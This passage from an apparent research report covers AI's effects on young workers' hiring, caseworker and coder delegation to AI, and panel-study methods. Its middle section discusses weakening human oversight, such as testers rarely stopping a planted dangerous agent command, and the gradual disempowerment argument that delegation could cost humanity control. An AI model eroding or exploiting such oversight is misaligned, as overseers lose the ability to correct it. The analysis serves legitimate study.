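| 10 | −5% | −20% | 0% |
| 15 | −7.5% | −20% | −20% |

Total employment falls by only half a per cent a year, which an ordinary boom could easily hide, but graduates have a fifth fewer openings from the first year. Experienced members of the profession start to become scarce only after ten years, and training replacements would then take another ten.

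This shortage might never matter, because by then AI may do much of the senior work too, or employers may recruit experienced people from other fields. Employers would be worst off if AI replaced junior work but not senior work.

Something similar may have begun in American offices. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. A pre-pandemic trend is a rough guide to 2026, and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap. But the number of white-collar jobs has also fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023. Other kinds of work gained 4.4 million jobs in that time, so total employment grew.

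### How long earlier losses lasted

Workers who lose a long-held job can earn less for many years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. In the long term, their annual earnings were on average 25% lower. The losses varied little by age and sex, but more by local job market and former industry. A programmer in a growing city might therefore lose much less than a steelworker did.

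Jacobson and colleagues built their earnings histories from administrative records for 5% of the state's workers. They found that earnings had started to fall before people left their jobs, so a study that used the last year in the old job as its baseline would have underestimated the loss.

People who have never had a job can also suffer lasting losses. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) linked Canadian university records to employer and employee data and found that people who graduated in a recession earned less for ten years. The 2006 working paper of the same title put the initial loss at about 9% of annual earnings. If that loss shrank steadily to zero over the ten years, it would add up to 45% of a year's pay.

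People who graduated in a recession started with lower-paying employers and partly caught up by moving to better ones. Graduates from more advantaged backgrounds suffered less. The early years matter so much because people get about 70% of their lifetime wage growth in their first ten years of work, according to NBER's *The Career Effects Of Graduating In A Recession*. Von Wachter's 2020 review of later studies, *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, reports that the losses tend to fade after ten to fifteen years.

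AI might do more lasting damage to careers than a recession, because recessions end and better firms start hiring again. If AI permanently removes entry-level jobs, there may be fewer good jobs to move up to. But the damage could also be smaller, because a recession affects most employers at once, while a graduate who cannot find work in software today can still look for it in health care.

Competition from Chinese imports is a closer parallel, since it permanently reduced demand for certain kinds of work. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American regions whose factories competed with Chinese ones to regions that were less exposed. *The China Syndrome* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. The surge in imports had ended by about 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock*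 (2021) found that employment rates and incomes in the affected regions were still depressed in 2019.

In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues followed individual workers as well as regions. Employment in the affected regions recovered after 2010, but mainly because young adults and immigrants took new jobs in services. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs, and they never fully made up their lost earnings. Someone who looked only at regional job totals would have concluded that the damage was over.

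### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence on AI and young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up.

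Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore lower than it would be if it had kept pace, by

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%.$$

Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations, so an 11% fall in employment among that 57% reduces total employment by only about 0.6%.

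The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs have not become more likely to leave than other young workers. Base salaries have hardly diverged, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on bonuses or shares, which can be a large part of pay in highly exposed jobs.

An earlier version of the study, from August 2025, reported a gap of 13%. That figure, unlike the current 19%, was adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing the two exaggerates the change. By the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened by four percentage points since.

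Critics have proposed several other explanations:

- **Interest rates.** The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and employers may have cut hiring in response. But the gap barely changes when the researchers adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and it kept widening after rates fell. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argue that rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much. Their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, however, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.
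- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues point out in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). By November 2022 they were roughly back to their position before the pandemic. A return to normal could explain the decline up to then, but not the further 18 points since between the most and least exposed groups.
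- **Remote work.** Managers may find it harder to train juniors who work from home. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler find that the link with AI exposure is much weaker once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same approach on the ADP records, and most of the link remained.
- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it falls from 19 to 6, which could be due to chance. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

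ADP's customers are also not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew to 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large national survey. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. So the finding seems fairly reliable for private-sector offices but much less so for the economy as a whole.

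Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This difference points towards AI, because interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but 19% is likely too high an estimate of its effect across the country.

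### Chatbot users in Danish registers

ADP removes employers' names from its records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that cut hiring were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check this in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. Statistics Denmark then linked the workers' answers to monthly records of their earnings and hours.

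People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a survey taken only once would have made AI look like the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard instead compared how the two groups' earnings changed after the release. They found no difference in these changes and could rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result was similar for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

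Denmark has also seen a decline in young workers. In the exposed occupations, the share of workers who were early in their careers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a level of around 8%. But it did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest extra fall consistent with the data is a third of a point, and about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. So their adoption could explain at most

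$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14$$

points, or less than a quarter of the decline.

That calculation assumes that AI affects hiring only where employers adopt it. But a translation agency could lose its customers to ChatGPT without using AI itself, and a bank could stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work next year. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers have been small, partly because 99.5% of the workers who did not use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. But everyone in the survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations, so the survey left out people whom employers had decided not to hire.

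The Danish records also end in December 2024, 18 months before the American ones, and AI tools have improved greatly since then. Timing cannot fully explain the different results, because the American gap was already large in 2024. Still, the Danish study is much better evidence about the first two years of chatbots than about AI agents that can complete a day's work. Repeating it with records from 2025 and 2026 would do much to settle the dispute.

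Danish chatbot users did start changing occupations more often. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Most of this difference is probably not due to AI, since people often change jobs because they have found a better-paid one. But if chatbots help people enter occupations that would otherwise take longer to learn, some careers could improve in ways that average earnings do not yet reflect.

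### Call-centre workers and computer science students

Call centres have long offered a way into office work in poorer countries. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters. Before that, it had not fallen year on year at any point from 2009 onward. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots.

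Revelio Labs also looked at where call-centre workers in middle-income countries go when they change jobs. Only 10.8% move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Call centres have always had high turnover, so these figures are evidence of an effect of AI only if workers who left before ChatGPT's release did better.

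AI could also move call-centre jobs between countries instead of eliminating them. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that workers can sell their labour abroad more easily when language is less of a barrier. An American call centre might close because AI helps workers in the Philippines serve its customers. Data from only one of the two countries would show jobs lost or gained, but not that they had moved.

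Students react to the job market years before they enter it. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026) notes that these estimates cover only 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse, so they may change.

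Rembert (2026) reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that US computer science programmes have lost 18.4% of their undergraduates and 27.1% of their graduate students over two years. Combined with the latest yearly figures, these losses imply that undergraduate enrolment fell by roughly 7% in 2025 and then 12%, while graduate enrolment fell by about 19% and then 10%.

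The two declines probably have different causes. The number of international graduate students dropped in 2025 as the US government restricted visas, which may explain much of the fall in graduate enrolment that year. But the number of international undergraduates rose by 3.2%, according to KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026), so visas are a poor explanation for the fall in undergraduate enrolment. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, thinks students are responding to news of technology layoffs and the rise of AI. Students also have reason to worry about jobs, since 7% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed in 2024, about three points more than the general rate.

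An 18-year-old who chooses nursing over computer science in 2026 won't be among the new programmers in about 2030. If employers then want more programmers than they can find, higher pay may attract new students, but those students will need another four years to graduate. If AI has taken over most programming by then, the students who stayed away will have chosen well. Researchers can't tell from enrolment figures alone which will happen.

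### What employment records can follow

Denmark has monthly records of every employee's job going back to 2008, including the employer, occupation, pay and hours, so researchers have a baseline from well before ChatGPT without having had to plan one. They can follow people who leave a firm and see whom the firm hires instead. They also lose very few people. The registers cover all 115,000 workers whom Humlum and Vestergaard invited to take their survey, although only about 22% gave complete answers.

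A payroll company's records are more limited. Workers disappear from ADP's data whether they move to an employer that doesn't use ADP, become unemployed or become self-employed. If young people are finding work at small start-ups that don't use ADP, Brynjolfsson and colleagues would count that shift as a loss of jobs.

Neither kind of record shows who uses AI or what for. Researchers who rely on exposure scores have to give every software developer the same score, whether she uses AI all day or never. Data on employers' AI spending would not show this either, because at Danish workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, provide them or offer training, 41% of workers had still used one at work.

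Employment records also contain little about the work itself. Two young accountants may have the same title, hours and salary even though one is learning to prepare accounts and the other only forwards what AI produces. If the second never learns to prepare them herself, the effect may not show up in her pay until she applies for a senior job.

People who never enter a profession are the hardest to find. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop appears in employment records only as a shop manager. Oreopoulos and colleagues could identify graduates whose careers had started badly because their data included university records. By linking university and employment records in a similar way, researchers could follow everyone who began a computer science degree in 2022, including those who never got a job in software. They would still have to ask these people how they use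 AI. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about AI use but did not record when each person had started using it, so they could not compare earnings just before and after.

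## How does the handing of decisions to AI build up?

Gradual delegation is the transfer of decisions from people to AI in small steps, each reasonable on its own. At first AI might only advise. Later it proposes decisions and staff approve them, and after a few years without trouble staff check only a sample. An accountant who only forwards what AI produces no longer decides how to treat a client's expenses, even if her name is on the accounts. As the people who could do the work without AI retire or change jobs, reversing the change gets harder, until no one is willing to do it.

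Records from AI coding tools show people handing over longer tasks and approving most individual actions. There is much less evidence on whether whole organisations go through the full sequence, because hardly anyone tracks it.

### A benefits office without caseworkers

A hypothetical benefits office employs 50 caseworkers, each paid £40,000 a year, to decide claims. The office pays £200,000 a year for an AI system. About once every ten years, the system develops a serious fault, such as misapplying a new rule, and wrongly refuses many claims. Each month of wrongful refusals costs £1 million in hardship, appeals and back payments, and the refusals continue until staff notice the fault and can decide the claims themselves.

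| Stage | Staff | Running cost per year | Months to correct a serious fault | Yearly cost including faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | £2.0m | – | £2.0m |
| AI advises | 40 | £1.8m | 0 | £1.8m |
| Staff approve AI's proposals | 25 | £1.2m | 1 | £1.3m |
| Staff check a sample | 10 | £0.6m | 4 | £1.0m |
| Experienced staff have left | 5 | £0.4m | 24 | £2.8m |

Each step lowers the running cost, which is the figure in the office's budget. But the final arrangement is more expensive than using no AI when the cost of faults is included, so nobody would have chosen it at the start.

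A series of real improvements can't add up to a loss, so at least one of the office's cost-benefit tests, in this case the last, must have left something out. The office probably never decided to do without experienced caseworkers. When one retired, nine others could still take over in an emergency, and replacing her would have cost £40,000 a year for no visible benefit. The same reasoning then applied to the next retirement, and the few people the office did hire had only ever worked with the AI. After six years there is a 53% chance that no serious fault has occurred ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$), so the office may conclude from its own experience that the risk is negligible.

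To decide claims by hand again, the office would have to train 50 new caseworkers. If training takes two years, their salaries alone would cost £4 million, ten times the office's yearly budget by then. It would have been cheapest to let AI make most decisions and keep ten people who could still do the job.

Staff can also lose control while still approving every case. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A caseworker who picks one of three options prepared by AI has formal authority, but she may never learn about a fourth option that the AI left out.

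Polish job centres once used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups, and clerks had the final say. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The low rate alone doesn't prove that they approved its results blindly, since an accurate algorithm rarely needs correcting. Their reasons for accepting its results are more worrying, since most lacked the time to consider each case, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

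Officials don't always defer to an algorithm, though. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low risk scores and disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history.

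### What users of coding agents approve

The most detailed figures on how such habits change come from AI agents that write code. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the work Claude does before it stops or someone interrupts it). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

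That is plausible, but the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they span at most about five months. Anyone who completes 750 sessions in that time is an unusually keen user and may have been more trusting from the start. If experienced users also give Claude more to do in each turn, they have more opportunities to interrupt it, and interruptions per action might not have risen.

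People also seem to supervise less closely when the work is harder. In software that Anthropic's customers built on its models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. This is partly because it is impractical to approve several hundred steps one by one.

People can approve an AI's action without checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back when the question seems worth their attention. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share who stopped it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

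An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made that check the default for many of its subscribers, replacing human approval. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for the change. Even so, the gap is large enough that the change probably makes most users safer. The change also hands another decision from people to AI, and it easily passes a cost-benefit test.

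OpenAI has published comparable data on its own agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. In a sample described in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), that share had reached 25.6% by May. More than 10% of users had three or more agents working at once at some point each week, which must make it harder to follow any one of them closely. The task lengths are rough because an AI model estimated them, and these figures don't show how carefully users check the results.

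### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that delegation could eventually cost humanity its influence over its own future, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police.
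3. If AI does the work instead, people lose much of this influence. A strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against regulation.
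6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

Competition drives the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that don't, and they expect countries to face the same pressure. Their best historical evidence for the second premise is states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

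One objection is that competition may reward human judgement. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do in a typical Claude Code session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. A company that got rid of everyone who understood its business would therefore get less out of its AI.

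But these sessions took place between October 2025 and April 2026, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that is better than experts at choosing what to do as well as at doing it. A company can also profit from its current experts without training anyone to replace them.

Another objection is that people will notice and resist. Jedlička (2026) complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Poland's government, for instance, decided to scrap its job-centre algorithm. Tom Davidson adds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem, and that they could use AI to help solve it.

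Kulveit and colleagues reply that a correction may only move the problem elsewhere. If governments tax AI companies to support people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on governments that no longer need their taxes. It can also be hard to see that a correction is needed while it is still easy to make, as when the benefits office still had ten experienced caseworkers and nothing seemed wrong.

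Handing decisions to AI may also benefit people. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to AI that reliably acts in their interests. He also expects people to remain rich without wages, because they would own the companies and machines. He thinks that unless AI systems pursue their own aims, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that owning companies doesn't mean controlling them, and many people do own shares for decades without influencing a single decision.

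In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful loss of power could be good, as when the aristocracy declined during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats' descendants could vote and earn a living like everyone else, while people who had lost all influence to AI might not be able to do either.

Much of this disagreement is about whether people could still change their minds after delegating decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate decisions all the time and keep ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. On that view, delegation becomes an existential danger only if those ways are permanently lost. The pressures in the first five premises seem plausible, and some already exist. The sixth premise requires that these pressures permanently overcome every attempt at resistance, and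 no study has come close to testing that.

In November 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke out against ceding control of society to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Axios linked such remarks to a view said to be common inside Anthropic. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that letting AI govern is a terrible idea, but that letting it do a specific task, such as driving a car, is a different matter. This distinction is hard to apply when delegation is gradual. The benefits office, for example, lost control of its decisions by automating one task at a time.

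### Why researchers need to follow organisations

Staff turnover left the benefits office unable to work without AI, so a panel study of its caseworkers might find that no individual had changed much. To detect the loss, researchers have to follow the office itself as people come and go. Studies of individual conversations also miss this loss, including the one in which Sharma and colleagues looked for users who repeatedly asked Claude what to do.

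Organisations also influence how much their staff delegate. The Polish clerks might have overridden the algorithm more often if they had had more time and more tolerant supervisors. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of people with business accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts and almost all of OpenAI's staff. Some of this gap probably arises because programmers, who need Codex more than most people do, are more likely to have business accounts. But they also point to differences in access to files, managers' expectations and how work is reviewed.

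Almost no panel study of organisations records what they delegate to AI. Business surveys usually record whether a company uses AI, but not whether AI advises its managers or decides for them. AI companies can see what their customers ask for, but often not what happens next. Anthropic, for example, cannot tell whether a customer's staff later review an agent's work. Customers could record this themselves, but publishing the results could create legal risk. If a hospital's staff approved 99% of an AI's recommendations, for instance, the hospital might have to explain that rate in court.

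It is also hard to tell who made a decision. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. But if AI drafts three options and a director signs one, a survey could credit the decision to either of them. Signatures would be a poor guide, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. It would be better to test whether staff catch planted errors or can still do the work without the AI.

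*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that leading AI developers disclose which research decisions they will always reserve for people, how they ensure staff form their own judgement before approving a proposal, and any cases where an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. Hospitals and benefits offices could report the same things. Annual reports would show which decisions an organisation had stopped reserving for people.

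Many public offices keep dated case files, so researchers could still work out how often senior staff changed a junior colleague's decision before AI arrived. But the files seldom show how long anyone thought about a case before signing it. Offices that want a baseline for this have to start recording it while people still make the decisions.

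## How can a long study isolate AI's effect?

Suppose a benefits office tests how well its caseworkers decide claims without AI in 2026 and again in 2036, and finds that they have got worse. AI could be the cause, but the caseworkers are also ten years older, the rules have become more complicated, and some of the best people have left. The office may also have bought more AI because its staff were already struggling. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to work out how well the same people would have done over the same ten years with less AI.

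The best way to isolate AI's effect is probably to run short randomised trials among the members of a long panel. No single method is enough, since few people will let researchers control their AI use for years, and the members of a panel choose how much AI they use.

### Which causes which?

Researchers with panel data often use a cross-lagged panel model to find out whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. If $L_t$ is a person's loneliness at wave $t$ and $U_t$ is her chatbot use, the model is

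$$L_t = a\,L_{t-1} + b\,U_{t-1} + \text{error}$$
$$U_t = c\,U_{t-1} + d\,L_{t-1} + \text{error}.$$

If $b$ is positive, people who used chatbots more at one wave were lonelier at the next wave than their earlier loneliness would predict. If $d$ is positive, lonelier people later used chatbots more.

This model mixes lasting differences between people with changes within a person over time, and the two can show opposite relationships. Raymaekers, Luyckx and Moons (2020), in *A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data*, give the example of exercise. People who exercise a lot have fewer cardiac arrests than people who don't, but a person is more likely to have a cardiac arrest on a day when they exercise more than usual.

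Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the mixture can produce effects that don't exist. Say that a share $s$ of the variation in both loneliness and chatbot use comes from lasting differences between people, and that these lasting parts have a correlation of $\rho$. The rest is temporary ups and downs that are unrelated to each other and gone by the next wave, so neither loneliness nor chatbot use affects the other. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derives formulas for what the cross-lagged model would report. In this case they give

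$$b = d = \frac{s(1-s)\rho}{1 - s^2\rho^2}.$$

If $s$ and $\rho$ are both 0.5, $b$ and $d$ are both about 0.13. Researchers would wrongly conclude both that chatbots make people lonelier and that loneliness leads to chatbot use. This happens because one loneliness score is only a rough guide to how lonely someone usually is. Among people with the same score, those who used a chatbot a lot that year are more likely to be generally lonely, so their chatbot use helps to predict their next score without affecting it.

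Hamaker and colleagues proposed a version of the cross-lagged panel model with random intercepts, which can estimate each person's usual level of loneliness and chatbot use. Researchers can then test whether people who use chatbots more than they usually do are lonelier than usual at the next wave. A lasting trait such as shyness can't explain that pattern as long as its effect stays the same. Raymaekers and colleagues applied the model to 429 adolescents with congenital heart disease, who were surveyed four times at nine-month intervals. When the adolescents were lonelier than usual, their quality of life tended to be lower nine months later, but a lower quality of life did not predict more loneliness.

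The random-intercept model needs at least three waves. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes that estimates from small samples can be unstable with fewer than four.

The model also doesn't rule out causes that change over time. If a woman loses her job, she may start talking to a chatbot immediately but become lonely only gradually. Her chatbot use comes before her loneliness, although the job loss caused both. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, explain that adjusting for earlier loneliness doesn't solve this, because the job loss had not yet affected her loneliness at that point. Large samples don't solve it either. *Inconclusive prospective associations between food insecurity, self-esteem, and depressive symptoms* makes this objection to a study of 13,893 Korean adults that used the random-intercept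 model on yearly data.

Researchers can account for job losses, illnesses and other likely causes by asking about them at every wave. Adjusting for these causes is harder when AI use also affects them. For example, a programmer who does well with AI might become a manager, write less code and get worse at coding. If researchers adjust for her promotion, they remove part of AI's effect. But if they ignore promotions, they may blame AI for declines caused by promotions it had nothing to do with. Rohrer and Murayama point to marginal structural models as a promising solution. These models give each person a weight that depends on how likely their AI use was, given their history up to then. They work only if researchers have recorded the relevant history.

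The random-intercept model is least useful for slow, steady effects, which are the main reason to run a long study. A programmer who relies heavily on AI every year never departs from her usual level of use, so her data contribute nothing to the model's estimate of AI's effect, even if she loses 2% of her skill a year. Cao also shows that, if the same pattern holds from wave to wave, the model can't distinguish a change that never fades, such as a permanent loss of skill, from a lasting difference between people.

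Defenders of the older cross-lagged panel model argue that many theories in psychology are about longer-lasting differences between people, according to Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. That is reasonable, but the model can't tell whether a lasting difference is an effect of AI or was there all along. For skills, a better study would test people before they use AI heavily, then compare how fast heavy and light users change. Even then, people who choose to use AI heavily may differ from those who don't.

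### Ageing, changing times and new generations

If people's scores on a writing test without AI fall by one point a year between the ages of 30 and 40, they may be getting worse with age (an age effect). Something such as AI may also be making everyone write worse (a period effect). And people born later may write better or worse because they grew up differently (a cohort effect). Researchers can't fully separate the three, because a person's age is the current year minus her year of birth. *Age period cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) notes that changing one while holding the other two constant would require a time machine or a way to alter people's age.

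A study of a single birth cohort measures only the sum of the age and period effects. Following several cohorts helps less than you might expect. In each case below, 30-year-olds score 70 in 2026 and 60 in 2036, when they are 40. A new group of 30-year-olds scores 70 in 2036.

| Possible explanation | Change per year of age | Change per calendar year | Change per later year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
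| Ageing alone | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some of each | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| The times, hidden by better newcomers | 0 | −1 | +1 |

AI does no harm in the first case, but in the last it could be making everyone's writing worse by a point a year. Because the scores are the same in both, no statistical technique can distinguish the two cases. Bell warns that techniques that seem to distinguish them rely on hidden assumptions.

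Researchers can narrow the possibilities by making explicit assumptions. Suppose tests from before ChatGPT show that people's writing doesn't improve in their thirties and gets worse by at most 0.2 points a year. If ageing still has the same effect, the period effect must be a fall of between 0.8 and 1 point a year. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, recommend such bounds. They also point out that only steady trends are ambiguous. If the scores of all age groups dropped suddenly in one year, steady ageing could not be the cause.

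It also helps to measure how much each person uses AI. Some of the people born in 1996 will have used AI heavily by 2036 and others hardly at all, and the difference in their scores can't be due to age, period or cohort. But this comparison misses any effect AI has on users and non-users alike, and it works only if some people hardly use AI.

### When people refuse to go without AI

Such people are already scarce among programmers. METR (2026), a research non-profit, found this when it tried to repeat a randomised trial of AI coding tools. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 programmers. The programmers listed roughly 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The ten who had taken part in the first trial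 were now about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were about 4% faster, but the margins of error for both groups included the possibility of no effect.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

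Programmers can change a trial's result considerably by keeping some tasks out of it. If AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% on the other half, it saves 30% on average. But if programmers keep out three-fifths of the tasks on which AI saves 50%, the measured saving will be only about 21%.

In a study of skills, refusals could hide harm instead of benefit, because people who can no longer work without AI have the most reason to avoid a test without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing. This would stop programmers from choosing which tasks to keep out of the trial, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Researchers running a long panel could ask for much less, such as two well-paid hours of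 tests without AI each year, and get people's agreement before they depend on AI.

Comparison groups also shrink when researchers don't intervene. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Age Limits Alone Won't Fix Smartphone Risks* (2026) describes a study of 1,959 American teenagers who had no smartphone at 13. A year later, 1,230 had one. If the rest got phones at the same yearly rate, only about 100 would still be without one at 16, and their families would probably be unusual in other ways.

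People who agree to go without a technology don't always do so. In a British trial with 309 households, teenagers commonly got round limits on social media by using tablets, laptops and old phones, according to CNA's *UK teens report sleep, wellbeing gains under social media restrictions, study shows*. Researchers should therefore record what people actually do, but still compare the groups as randomly assigned, since teenagers who follow a rule probably differ from those who evade it.

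### Arranging for people to use AI differently

If few people will give up AI for good, researchers can instead ask some people to start later. In a delayed-access trial, everyone eventually gets the technology, but researchers randomly choose who has to wait. Huo Family Foundation (2026) is funding one such trial on smartphones, ONSET Mobile, which Adam Hampshire leads at King's College London. The researchers will recruit about 800 children and randomly assign half to get a smartphone around six months later. They will follow the children's thinking skills, mental health and daily lives for 24 months. King's College London says the study will examine how the increase in social media and AI use after a first smartphone affects children's development.

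With about 400 children per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations if nobody dropped out or bought a phone early. If a quarter of the families who were supposed to wait bought a phone early, the difference would have to be at least about 0.26 standard deviations for the trial to detect it reliably. Near the end of the trial, one group will have had phones for roughly two years and the other for a year and a half, so the trial can't show what happens to children who wait until they are 16.

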